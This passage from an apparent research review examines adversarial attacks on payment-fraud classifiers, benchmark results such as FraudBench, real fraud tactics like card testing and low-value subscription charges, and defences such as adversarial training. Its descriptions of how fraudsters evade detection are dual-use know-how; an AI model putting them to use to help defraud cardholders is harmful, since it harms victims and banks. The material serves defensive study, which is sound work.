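The researchers drew a random tenth of each dataset, trained on 60% of that sample and tested on 20%. They repeated everything three times and averaged the results. The targets were a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the scores of those two models and a logistic regression.

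The main attack, CAPGD, is white-box because it follows the model's gradient. It takes ten steps and can move each feature by at most 0.1, which is 0.1 standard deviations for numerical features. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of $9,000, the attack could change an amount by at most $900.

The paper compares three protocols, or sets of rules:

- Under the unconstrained protocol, the attack can produce any record, possible or not.
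- Under the filtered protocol, the attack runs in the same way, and the researchers then discard the records that break a rule.
- Under the constrained protocol, the program repairs the record after every step. A stricter version also freezes the fields that an attacker couldn't change.

For example, a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the attack raises the loan to $10,500 without changing the instalment, the record is impossible and the filter discards it. The repair step instead recalculates the instalment as $348.75, and the attack continues from the corrected record.

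The next table gives the results for the neural network. The scores are PR-AUC, which works like the average precision described earlier. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of frauds in the data. A feasible success is a record that obeys every rule and that the network classifies differently after the attack.

| Data | Score, no attack | Score, unconstrained | Score, repaired and frozen | Feasible successes, filtered | Feasible successes, repaired | Feasible successes, repaired and frozen |
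|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 cards | 0.683 | 0.598 | – | 0 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loans, filtering left 3.7 successes on average, while repairing records and freezing fields gave 2,832.3. With repair alone, the attack fooled the network about as often, an implied total of about 2,830 successes, but only 73.2% of them were feasible. Freezing fields as well made all of them feasible, probably because the attack could no longer break rules about the borrower's credit record, such as that open accounts can't outnumber total accounts. The constraints therefore barely hindered this attacker, and filtering missed nearly all of the feasible attacks.

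The figure of 2,832 is not an estimate of how many frauds would get past a bank. The network predicts which loans will default, and a borrower who defaults hasn't necessarily lied. The attacker knows the whole model. The count includes changes in either direction, so it can include good loans that the attack made look risky, which no applicant would want. The network was also weak to begin with, scoring 0.308 when guessing would score about 0.2.

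### Feasible records and capable attackers

Freezing fields gave the opposite result on IEEE-CIS. Repairing the records raised the number of feasible successes from 0 to 93.7 out of roughly 11,800 test purchases, but freezing the fields outside the attacker's control cut it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that feasibility and capability are separate questions, since a record can obey every rule and still be one the attacker cannot produce.

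The difference between the two datasets depends on whether the attacker controls the features that the model relies on. Loan applicants report many of the important fields themselves, while in IEEE-CIS much of the useful information is in fields that the payment company computes. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) provides some independent support for this. Removing 34 features that link accounts and past activity lowered a model's AUC by 0.029, compared with 0.005 for removing a group that included the amount and timing.

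FraudBench's constrained protocol is harder than real fraud in one way but still easier in another, because its rules cover only what the researchers could write down. As in the *FRAUD-RLA* test bed, the attack can raise a payment's amount while the card's aggregated features stay unchanged. The result satisfies the rules on valid categories and positive amounts, but no real payment would produce it.

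The attack is harder in this test because the attacker can't switch categories, whereas a real thief can buy from a different type of merchant. Each category is a column containing 0 or 1, and the attack can change a column by at most 0.1. The repair step then picks the category with the highest value, which is always the original one.

### Which model looks strongest?

Square Attack needs only scores, so Zeng and colleagues used it to compare all three models. They ran it under the unconstrained and filtered protocols but not the constrained one.

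| Data | Neural network, unconstrained | XGBoost, unconstrained | Ensemble, unconstrained | Neural network, filtered | XGBoost, filtered | Ensemble, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 cards | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

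Without constraints, the neural network did best on IEEE-CIS and XGBoost did worst, but filtering reversed the order. On the loan data, the best model changed from XGBoost to the ensemble. On Sparkov, XGBoost stayed first, but the other two models swapped places.

Neither ranking is much use to a bank. The unconstrained ranking includes impossible records. The filtered one is probably little more than a ranking on ordinary fraud, because the neural network's filtered score is within 0.003 of its score without any attack on the three datasets with rules. Zeng and colleagues warn against reading filtered scores as a measure of robustness. The most useful comparison would be Square Attack under the constrained protocol, with fields frozen.

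The choice of measure can also change how the models rank. On IEEE-CIS without constraints, XGBoost had the worst score but the fewest changed classifications: 109, compared with 192 for the neural network and 214 for the ensemble.

HopSkipJump was so slow that the researchers ran it only on XGBoost, and not on every dataset. Its results were close to Square Attack's on the loans (0.185 against 0.179) and IEEE-CIS (0.060 against 0.037). On the 2013 card payments, however, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, so someone who ran only Square Attack would have concluded that XGBoost was safe on these data. One possible reason for the difference is that HopSkipJump in its standard form starts from an accepted record and doesn't limit the size of the change.

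### Defences under the strictest rules

Zeng and colleagues also tested three defences with repair and frozen fields. The most effective was adversarial training, which adds attacked records with their correct labels to the training data. It raised the neural network's score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. On the loans and IEEE-CIS, the defended network scored higher under attack than the undefended network did without one. The training may have improved the network in general, or made it harder for this particular attack to follow. Testing a second type of attack would help to show which.

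Clipping values more than three standard deviations from the mean didn't help. It left the loan score at 0.105 and lowered the other two, to 0.367 on IEEE-CIS and 0.326 on Sparkov. The attack moves values by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so clipping rarely affects those changes, but it removes extreme values, which are often a sign of fraud.

The ensemble scored 0.108 on the loans, 0.093 on Sparkov and 0.030 on IEEE-CIS. These scores are hard to compare with the network's because the attack needs a gradient and XGBoost has none. On the 2013 payments, where the researchers could apply no constraints, the ensemble scored best, at 0.794. But that test set contained only about ten frauds, and the undefended network's score there had a standard deviation of 0.26 across the three runs.

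### Other ways a test can mislead

Testing on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments can make a classifier look far more practical than it is. Lunghi and colleagues attacked a random forest whose alerts were about 95% correct, because half of their simulated payments were frauds. At a bank with a million payments a day and 0.2% fraud, the same classifier would raise about 42,000 alerts daily, and fewer than 4% of them would be correct.

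The damage is greater if researchers balance the data before they split it. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, made this mistake deliberately on the 2013 card payments. They created new frauds with a common method that interpolates between existing ones, so the test set contained near-copies of frauds from the training set. A very simple neural network then caught 99.9% of frauds. The paper lists several published detectors whose designers appear to have made the same mistake.

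Anonymised features make feasibility impossible to measure. In FraudBench, every altered record from the 2013 payments counts as feasible because nobody can write a rule for 28 principal components, so filtering changes nothing. FraudBench uses the dataset as a control for this reason, but a reader who saw only the perfect feasibility figure could easily take it as evidence of a realistic attack.

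Synthetic frauds follow the patterns their designers chose. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* chapter reports that a small decision tree learned different rules from real card payments than from the book's simulated ones. An attack that beats a classifier trained on simulated fraud may only be exploiting a gap in the simulator's patterns.

Random splits let a classifier train on payments made after the ones it is tested on. The same chapter describes about 1,000 frauds a day on slightly more than 300 cards, or about three per card. If researchers train on a random 80% of payments, then for each fraud in the test set there is about a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the training set contains at least one of the card's other two frauds. The classifier can then recognise the card's recent history instead of the fraud.

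Splitting the data by time can also change which model looks best. On IEEE-CIS, Uddin found that a neural network for sequences had an AUC of 0.921 on a random split, ahead of XGBoost's 0.902. When both models trained on the earliest 75% of purchases and predicted the rest, the network's AUC fell to 0.858, below XGBoost's 0.900.

The effect varies by model. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found that 190 of 428 features in IEEE-CIS had shifted between the first and second halves of the data, but the study's simple linear model didn't get consistently worse. Dasari therefore rejected the dataset as a test of retraining.

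These studies measure ordinary detection, but the evidence on attacks comes from the related field of computer intrusion detection. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a neural network's robustness to attack fell from 0.909 on a random split to 0.803 on a split by time, while XGBoost's fell only from 0.998 to 0.982. FraudBench uses random splits, so it may overstate the robustness of its neural networks more than that of XGBoost.

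Counting payments instead of victims makes it unclear how well the thief did. In Carminati and colleagues' surrogate experiment, the random forest let 62% of payments through under one plan but still caught at least one fraud against 68% of victims. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* chapter recommends counting each card once, because investigators check all of a card's recent payments when they call the customer. Its test procedure also removes a card once the detector has found it.

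### Benchmarks for other tabular data

FraudBench builds on work outside fraud. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) introduced an attack on tabular data that respects the rules between features. The attack combines CAPGD, which uses gradients, with a genetic search, which tries many variations of a record and keeps the best. FraudBench uses only CAPGD. The genetic search doesn't need a gradient, so it could attack XGBoost under the constrained protocol, but FraudBench's experiments don't include that test.

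*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used the combined attack on more than 200 models. Its five datasets cover botnets, loans, malware, phishing and intensive care, and it includes no payment data or tree models. It still supports FraudBench's main finding, because with ordinary training, a model's robustness to unconstrained attacks had no relation to its robustness when the attack had to obey the rules.

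It also gives a reason for caution about adversarial training. On a version of the Lending Club data, this defence raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3% for one network, TabTransformer, but lowered it from 53.6% to 12.1% for another, STG. STG's accuracy without an attack also fell, from 66.4% to 15.6%. The benefit that Zeng and colleagues measured on one simple network may therefore not carry over to the network a bank uses.

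### The missing test

No published experiment appears to compare all four families of attack under the same rules, with a limited number of cards and a classifier that changes. *FRAUD-RLA* compares reinforcement learning with mimicry against a fixed classifier. Biarese's thesis tests surrogate attacks against a bank that retrains every two weeks. FraudBench includes query-based attacks but doesn't penalize the attacker for failed queries. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues called for simulators to test attacks under delayed feedback and changing classifiers. Of the 53 studies of attacks on tabular models that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, only five focus on finance.

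For a test to be decisive, it matters most that the attacker submits raw payments and the test system computes the aggregated features. Every payment is then feasible, and each one changes the card's history. The 2013 payments and IEEE-CIS can't be used this way because they lack the information needed to compute most of their features. An open version of the test could use the Fraud Detection Handbook's simulator. A bank would need to repeat the test on its own records, because simulated fraud is a poor guide to real fraud.

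The bank's side of the test should work like a real bank:

- The classifier trains on past payments and scores later ones, with a gap between the two because labels arrive late. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies* chapter uses a week for each of the training, gap and test periods, and describes repeating the procedure on earlier periods to show how much the results vary.
- The classifier learns only from frauds that investigators or cardholders have found. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* chapter notes that some frauds stay hidden for months, so a fixed gap of one week is a simplification.
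- Every model raises the same number of alerts, at most 1% of payments.
- The bank blocks a card when it detects a fraud, and the attacker learns only that the card has stopped working.
- The bank retrains on a fixed schedule. In Dasari's simulations, this beat waiting for signs of trouble by 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy after abrupt or gradual changes, for models that stay the same between retrainings. On IEEE-CIS, a detector designed to spot such changes used up its whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trials.

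Each attacker should get the same number of cards. A sensible starting point is 300, which matches the number of compromised cards in one day of the Handbook's real data. Runs with 30 and 3,000 cards would show how the ranking of attackers changes with the number of cards. The query-based, reinforcement learning and mimicry attackers could start with only a sample of genuine payments. The surrogate attacker would also need labelled data, which should come from a different bank. A second round could give all four attackers the victim's history, as in an account takeover.

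The test also needs two simple baselines, unmodified frauds and random payments. Random payments beat the published attacks in earlier work. The test should also include the combination of mimicry and trial and error suggested earlier.

The main results should be the money taken per card, minus the price of the card, and the share of cards on which the bank catches a fraud. One run with 300 cards per attack would be too small to separate attacks with similar results. If about half the cards escape detection, the difference between two attacks has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a gap smaller than about 8 points could be chance. Repeating the test in several later periods would reduce this uncertainty. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) uses the earliest 60% of transactions for training and divides the rest into four equal, consecutive periods, a layout that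 would suit these repeated tests.

Finally, the researchers should repeat every test with retraining switched off. If an attack does equally well with and without retraining, the daily updates aren't protecting the bank against it. If it works only against the fixed classifier, its published success rates probably overstate the risk to a bank that updates its model regularly.

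## Do real fraudsters attack classifiers in these ways?

The publicly documented ways that real fraudsters adapt are simpler than any of the four families of attack. Criminals test whether card numbers work, keep payments small and wait until a period of extra checking is over. No public case appears to show a criminal training a surrogate of a bank's classifier or running a learning algorithm against one. Such attacks may be rare, or banks may be failing to notice or report them.

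### Card testing and enumeration

Card testing means attempting a payment to find out whether a card works. Enumeration is a form of card testing in which the criminal doesn't have the full card details and uses software to guess them. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) covers guesses at the card number, expiry date and security code made through online purchases.

Visa counted hundreds of millions of suspected enumeration transactions in the second half of 2024. It estimated that enumeration led to about $1.1 billion in fraud in one year, about 3% of the Nilson Report's figure for losses on all payment cards worldwide in 2024. The next table adds figures from Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) and the press release for its autumn report, Visa (2026).

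| Period | Enumeration activity | Losses that followed |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | Transactions up 22% on the previous half-year | About $1.1 billion in one year |
| July–December 2025 | Separate attacks blocked up 13% | Down 16% on a year earlier |
| January–June 2026 | Volume up 35% on a year earlier | Down 21.4% on a year earlier |

In the first half of 2026, losses per unit of testing were about 42% lower than a year earlier (0.786/1.35 ≈ 0.58). Visa partly credits its own blocking. The counts are Visa's own, and detected testing can rise because of better detection as well as more testing.

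The losses may also come long after the testing. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) linked 85% to 93% of the accounts in card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Some of the testing in early 2026 could therefore lead to fraud in 2027.

Criminals can also buy testing as a service. Recorded Future, a security company, counts tens of millions of validations by services on the messaging app Telegram.

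### Why card testing is not a query attack

Card testing resembles a query-based attack because the criminal submits many payments and learns from the responses. But the responses are about the card. A failed guess usually means that the card number doesn't exist or that another detail is wrong. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the bank checks these details before the classifier scores anything, so the criminal learns nothing about the classifier from a failed guess. A successful test shows only that one payment, often a small one, went through on one card.

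Guessing card numbers also costs less than searching for a classifier's boundary, because the searcher loses a card with almost every flagged query and the guesser has no card to lose. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million attempts in half a year, Visa's figures work out to roughly $3 or less of later fraud per attempt. A thief who paid $50 for each card and lost one every second query would spend $25 per query, so would lose money at that rate of return.

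Card testing leaves its clearest traces at the shop. A thief may try each card only once, but the shop receives a run of unfamiliar cards and an unusual share of declines, which would show up in the terminal's aggregated features. Visa reports that criminals now spread their tests across merchants around the world, so that each shop receives too few to trigger its limits. The pattern is then visible mainly to a card network, which sees payments at all the shops. A successful test also stays in the card's history, but if the thief waits a year to use the card again, the test will have dropped out of the daily and monthly windows that many aggregated features use.

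A criminal with a stock of working cards could use them to probe the classifier itself. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues described this brute-force attack as something fraudsters "could attempt". They added that real attempts are "much more sophisticated and at times, successful as well", but gave no example. One of the four researchers works at Worldline, a payment processor, so the remark may be based on cases that the company can't publish.

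### Adapting to rules and to cardholders

Criminals spread tests across shops in response to rules that count attempts, and Visa describes a similar response to rules about time. In provisioning fraud, a criminal registers someone else's card in a phone wallet. Banks watch newly registered cards closely, and Visa found that criminals increasingly wait a week or more before spending. The rate of provisioning fraud in the first seven days after registration fell by 29% in 2024.

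Waiting could explain that fall, because Visa counts a payment as provisioning fraud only if it happens within those seven days. Better checks at registration could also explain it. To tell the two explanations apart, a bank would have to count fraud on the same cards over several months.

The best-documented case of criminals making fraud look ordinary involves no AI. In November 2025, Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that coordinates prosecutions, announced 18 arrests over a suspected 300-million-euro fraud based on fake online subscriptions. The suspects allegedly used the card details of more than 4.3 million people between 2016 and 2021, according to The Record's *Europe police bust global fraud ring that used German payment firms*. Europol, the EU's police agency, said the charges were usually under 50 euros to avoid detection (cited in Kirui, 2025, *Cyprus Shell Firms Helped Power a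 €300M Global Credit Card Scam*). AMLP Forum, an anti-money-laundering site, adds that the charges had deliberately vague descriptions and puts the number of subscriptions at about 19 million.

These figures average about 70 euros per cardholder and 16 euros per subscription. The charges were supposed to recur, so either most were well below 50 euros or many subscriptions never brought in any money.

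This is the closest case to mimicry on the public record, although the disguise seems to have been aimed at the cardholder at least as much as at a classifier. A vague description on a statement doesn't affect a model that scores amounts and times, but it can keep a customer from phoning the bank. Lunghi and colleagues' view that card thieves don't need to look normal to people fits badly with a scheme that allegedly ran for five years and depended on customers not noticing.

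The case also weakens the assumption in *FRAUD-RLA* that having to control a terminal makes some attacks less practical. Here the suspects allegedly ran the merchants through shell companies, and five executives of German payment firms were among those arrested. A group in that position shapes the shop's payment history as well as the payments. Banks that rely on terminal features to catch fraud need to consider that the merchant may be the fraudster.

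### Do thieves study the cardholder first?

For ordinary card theft, the most direct evidence comes from the Brussels group behind *FRAUD-RLA*. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues published a method for generating artificial frauds as training data, which models fraud as a process over time. Citing the group's earlier work, *FRAUD-RLA* says that the cardholder's past behaviour doesn't seem to influence most fraudsters' first fraud with a newly stolen card. If thieves were imitating their victims, a cardholder's past spending amounts and habits would help to predict that first fraud.

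The finding may mean that thieves don't know the card's history, which is Lunghi's interpretation in his doctoral thesis, or that they know something about it and don't bother to use it. The first explanation suits a stolen card number, but the second matters more when a criminal has taken over an online account and can see its history. The group's data on card fraud don't show what happens in those cases.

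The finding also covers only the time before the first fraud. After that, the thief has seen at least one response and can react to it, for instance by switching cards after a decline. He and colleagues included this behavior in their generator. The public evidence therefore fits thieves who respond to declines better than it fits thieves who imitate a particular customer.

The model of fraudsters hasn't yet produced better detectors. Lunghi's thesis reports that the artificial frauds the model generates perform about as well as those from other leading methods. This result neither contradicts the finding about cardholders nor independently supports it.

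Bank transfers are different because malware can read the victim's account. In 2018, Carminati and colleagues knew of no banking Trojan (malware that hijacks a customer's online banking) that could carry out their mimicry attack, but they wrote that Trojans "may someday" include techniques for evading fraud analysis. The bank's staff did recognise the study's cruder disguise, a series of modest daily transfers, as typical of real attacks.

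It is unclear whether the 2018 statement still holds. The malicious apps that Visa described in 2025 relay card signals or trick shop terminals into approving payments offline, and nothing in Visa's description suggests that they choose payments to match the victim's habits. But those apps attack cards and terminals, so they are poor evidence about online banking. The Trojans of 2018 could already read an account and make transfers from it, but they had no way to choose the transfers. That calculation is not difficult. The absence of known cases may have more to do with incentives, since a criminal who waits a month to learn a customer's habits risks losing access to the account.

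### AI tools: cases and warnings

More reports of AI in payment fraud appeared in 2026, but most concern stages of the crime other than attacking the classifier. *Hackers spent just $200 using AI*, in Tom's Guide, describes the theft of thousands of payment cards, which happens before any classifier scores a payment. The City of London Police counted 956 cases of AI-linked fraud in 2025/26, up from 193 the year before, according to AMLP Forum. That count covers fraud of every kind, including scams in which the victim makes the payment, and it depends on someone noticing that AI was involved.

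The claims relevant to classifiers come from Visa and are much less specific. In November 2026, Visa said that criminals use AI and autonomous agents to look for weaknesses, write phishing messages, refine malicious code and "test payment controls". It gave no cases, figures or descriptions of tools alongside this claim. "Payment controls" could mean the fraud classifier, or equally the limits on the number of attempts or the checks on a card's security code. Visa also said that AI has created no entirely new categories of fraud and mainly makes existing attacks faster, larger and more precise.

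Visa's strongest statement is a forecast. *Visa alerte sur une fraude plus automatisée et mondiale* (2026), a French news summary that a user named gars d1 reposted on a stock-market forum, reports that Visa lists the misuse of advanced agents as an emerging threat. Visa says these agents "could" test anti-fraud controls continuously and adapt their tactics in real time. *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, states that AI agents allow criminals to do this, so someone who read only that account could mistake the prediction for an observation.

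Visa has also reported that mentions of "AI Agent" on underground forums rose by 477%, but it gave no starting number, so the rise could have been from 13 to 75 or from 1,300 to 7,500. Forum mentions are evidence of interest, and some are probably advertising. *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (American Banker, May 2026) quotes Michael Jabbara, who heads Visa's payment risk unit, saying that AI had "dramatically lowered the barrier to entry for fraud". Visa sells fraud protection, so it is reasonable to ask for cases that support the warning, though not to dismiss it.

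Even a capable AI agent would use up cards and couldn't see a stolen card's history, but it can reduce the labour of planning and making payments. Labour matters more in account takeover, where the criminal has to study each victim separately, so that seems the most likely place for AI to change what fraudsters do.

A surrogate attack needs payment records, and breaches may be making those easier to get. Visa linked third-party providers, such as payment processors, to 56% of the compromised card details it identified in the first half of 2026. Incidents at such providers rose by 62% compared with the previous half-year. These figures don't show how often thieves also took the past payments, with fraud labels, that a surrogate needs.

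### What the records miss

Because an unnoticed fraud enters the bank's records as genuine, records of known fraud understate the most successful evasion.

Suppose thieves imitate their victims in 100 of every 1,000 card frauds. If cardholders or investigators catch 40% of those and 90% of the rest, imitation will make up 40 of the 850 known frauds, or less than 5%. Imitation would then appear about half as common as it really was in labelled data like the Brussels group's. The bias is probably small for purchases of several hundred euros, which most people notice, and larger for charges like those in the subscription case.

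Records can also be missing altogether. The bank in the 2018 Banksealer study knew of no frauds among its transfers, although the usual fraud rate implies about 700 to 7,000. The bank may have removed the known frauds, as it did for the 2020 experiment, or this channel may have had very little fraud. Either way, the data couldn't show whether anyone had tried to evade Banksealer.

Criminal cases take years to become public. In the subscription case, the fraudulent charges ended in 2021 and the arrests came in November 2025. If a gang used AI against a bank's classifier in 2026 and the investigation took as long, the details might not emerge until about 2030.

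The payment logs that banks and processors already hold would provide better evidence than any of these sources. If a gang is probing a classifier, the amounts or times of its payments should shift in a consistent direction after declines, across cards that share a device or a shop. Ordinary card testing should not show this drift, because the tester only wants to find out whether each card works. Banks rarely publish such analyses, partly because doing so would show criminals what the banks can see.

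## Which defences raise the cost of which attacks?

Attackers need feedback if they learn from declines, and data if they train a surrogate. All of them need some control over the features that the classifier uses, and those who learn slowly need the classifier to stay the same for a while. A bank can make each of these harder to get, though this usually makes things somewhat worse for honest customers. In 2025, Fok and colleagues described the use of established defences on card fraud models as largely unexplored, so most entries in this table are inferences from how the attacks work.

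| Defence | Hurts most | Largely leaves alone | Cost to genuine customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform decline messages | Query-based, reinforcement learning | Surrogate, mimicry | They don't learn why a payment failed |
| Limits on repeated attempts | Query-based, reinforcement learning | Surrogate, mimicry | Blocks after typing errors |
| Guarding payment records and the model | Surrogate | Query-based, reinforcement learning, mimicry of customers in general | None |
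| Card and terminal aggregates | All four, if the thief has only a card number | Surrogate and mimicry attacks by someone who can read the account | Alerts when habits change |
| Adversarial training | Surrogate, score-based queries | Mimicry of customers in general (untested) | More false alarms or more missed fraud |
| Extra checks on vulnerable customers | Surrogate and mimicry attacks on chosen victims | Attacks on everyone else | More checks on irregular spenders |
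| Retraining or switching classifiers | Query-based, reinforcement learning | Mimicry | Slightly worse detection |

### Feedback

Hiding the reason for a decline slows a thief's learning, but the effect may be modest. Suppose one kind of payment passes the classifier 60% of the time and another passes 40% of the time. By the rule of thumb in the reinforcement learning section, a thief needs about 100 attempts at each to tell them apart. Suppose also that 30% of payments fail for unrelated reasons, such as a low balance. If decline messages give the reason, the thief can ignore those failures and needs about 143 attempts at each (100/0.7). If all declines look the same, the pass rates become 42% and 28%, and the thief needs about 186 attempts at each, or 30% more.

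It also leaves honest customers not knowing why a payment was declined. A bank can mostly avoid this by giving the reason in its own app, which a thief with only a card number can't open.

Delaying the block makes the thief's feedback less clear, but it is more expensive because it lets through one more payment per card. Deliberate delay makes sense only if hiding the information is worth more than that payment.

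Limits on repeated attempts mainly hinder attackers who need many tries on the same card, device or shop. A limit per card adds little if the classifier already catches most frauds, and it does nothing against attackers who use each card once. The reinforcement learning agent lost only about 60 cards in its first 300 payments against the neural network, so a limit per card would not have stopped it. Limits per device or per shop would slow it more, although criminals already spread card tests across shops to stay under such limits.

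Human review can give away information too. If investigators always check the highest scores, an attacker can aim just below the cut-off. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong et al.) makes the choice of alerts partly random. It uses reinforcement learning to train a defender and an attacker, each learning the best response to the other's strategies, and tests the resulting review policy on intrusion detection and fraud. But investigators then spend some time on lower-risk payments, so they miss some ordinary fraud and phone more honest customers.

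### Data

Keeping payment records and the trained model secure places no burden on customers. Protecting the model matters more than hiding the list of features. In the bank-transfer experiments of Paladini and colleagues, an attacker with full knowledge stole an average of about €294,000 from customers protected by a random forest, compared with €55,000 for a black-box attacker. An attacker who knew only the features and the retraining schedule did not consistently steal more than the black-box attacker. Secrecy does little against attacks that imitate customers in general, which need only about a thousand genuine payments to learn from.

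The same researchers designed a defence against an attacker who already has the data. This attacker reads a victim's history and starts with transfers that fit it. Each fraud that goes undetected also poisons the bank's training data, so the attacker can raise the amounts after the next retraining.

The defence uses the fact that the attacker can copy the victim's amounts and times but has to send the money to a different account, usually from a different connection. At each update, the bank

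1. trains the classifier as usual;
2. picks random genuine transfers, keeps their amounts and times, and replaces the recipient, the connection and the session with other values;
3. recalculates the aggregated features and keeps only the altered transfers that the classifier passes;
4. puts these into the training data in place of the originals, labelled as fraud, and trains again.

Paladini and colleagues simulated two months of attacks on 30 customers at a time, using the bank-transfer datasets described earlier. The table shows the average amount stolen across three attack strategies when the bank retrains its classifier every two weeks.

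| Detector | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, with defence | White-box, no defence | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
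| Active learning | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |

The defence nearly stopped the black-box attack on XGBoost and the random forest. It did little to protect the active learning system, and under one strategy the attacker took 32% more than before. The white-box attacker, who knew about the defence, still never triggered an alert but found fewer transfers that would pass.

The defence works mainly by catching the first attempt. Frauds that got past it still poisoned the classifier. Against the support vector machine, these thefts sometimes grew faster than before, although the total fell sharply.

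Two established alternatives did much worse. Anomaly detectors, which look for unusual records in the training data, gave no consistent benefit because these frauds look like the victim's normal transfers. Standard adversarial training, which edits the features directly, let the black-box attacker take 13% more from customers protected by the neural network. Training on altered transfers that a customer's account could really make therefore seems very important.

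The main drawback is false alarms, which rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. Before the defence, the detectors flagged between 4% and 9% of genuine transfers. A 5% rate would rise to between 5.7% and 9.1%. A bank that can review 1% of its transfers would have to raise the threshold for flagging a lot, and the experiments don't show how much of the protection would remain.

### Control over features

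Aggregated features make a classifier harder to fool when the thief has only a card number. In tests on simulated card payments, mimicry lost most of its effect against the random forest when the thief had no access to the card's or the terminal's history.

Evidence from a live payment system shows that payment history also helps catch ordinary fraud. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested language models on payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. One model caught 21.6 percentage points less fraud than a standard gradient-boosted classifier when it saw only the current payment, but 5.0 points more when it also saw the customer's recent payments.

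History gives less protection if the classifier doesn't use it enough. The reinforcement learning agent got 97% of its payments past a neural network without access to either history. Adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on what the attacker can't change. It was the strongest defence Zeng and colleagues tested, but their attack could change an amount without changing the card's totals.

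Melo and colleagues at Feedzai fixed that problem in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation*. They change only fields that a fraudster can influence: the amount, the time, the location, the network connection and the card. They carry each change through to the aggregated features. If the program cuts the 120-euro payment in the earlier example to 40 euros, the card's 24-hour total falls from 175 to 95 euros.

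Sums are easy to update exactly, but recalculating every time window during training would be slow, so a second model estimates the new values for cards. For busy shops, the program looks up the average value at the new time.

The training starts with an ordinary gradient-boosted classifier. The program takes a sample of known frauds, searches for changes that lower their scores, and adds the altered frauds to the training data with the correct label. It repeats this until the classifier stops improving on a separate set of attacked payments.

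Each change has a cost to the attacker, which the researchers set after interviewing fraud experts:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network connection | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

An attacker with a budget of 30 can't change cards, while one with a budget of 100 can make every change at once. The numbers are illustrative, but they reflect a thief's situation better than the distance measures used in image research. For example, the largest cuts to the transaction amount cost more than the largest increases because they also remove most of the profit.

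The experiment used about 34 million online card payments, with later weeks held back for testing. The researchers measured how well the classifier caught fraud while flagging at most 1% of genuine payments. Adversarial training prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the undefended classifier did no better than guessing.

The defended classifiers scored 4% to 7% lower on ordinary fraud, and the drop was largest for those trained on the strongest attacks. Because the measure caps false alarms at 1%, most of this drop would come from missed fraud rather than extra alerts. Customers would be slightly more likely to find a fraudulent payment on their statement.

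Melo and colleagues gave their attacker the classifier's scores and, in the simplest search, 500 tries per fraud, far more than a thief gets. But they tested the defended classifiers with the same kinds of change used to train them. Mimicry or a learning agent may find payments that this search missed. A bank could run those attacks on a copy of its own classifier and add the successful payments to the training data.

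Changing cards was one of the most effective tactics in these tests because each new card starts a new history. Per-card aggregates are therefore weakest against a thief with many cards. Per-shop or per-device aggregates still link the payments, unless the criminals run the shop themselves, as the suspects in the subscription case allegedly did.

### Customers who are harder to protect

Aggregated features give little information about a customer who has made few payments. In the 2018 test of mimicry attacks on bank transfers, Banksealer caught a much smaller share of the disguised frauds when the test included customers with little payment history.

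The Coinbase results show a similar pattern for ordinary fraud. Tan and colleagues' full system blocked a larger share of the total value of fraud than the standard classifier, by 11.7 percentage points overall and by 43.5 points among payments with at least three earlier ones to compare. More than a third of the payments in the sample had no earlier payment. More computation can't make up for a missing history, so new customers may need an extra check, such as a one-time code, until they have a payment history.

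A long purchase history doesn't guarantee protection. *FRAUDability* used 3.2 million purchases from an online shop and trained a model to predict how much a thief could steal from each customer unnoticed. It included only customers with at least 30 purchases, about 1% of the total, so it doesn't test customers with short histories. High risk was associated with the average amount, the variation in amounts and the time between purchases.

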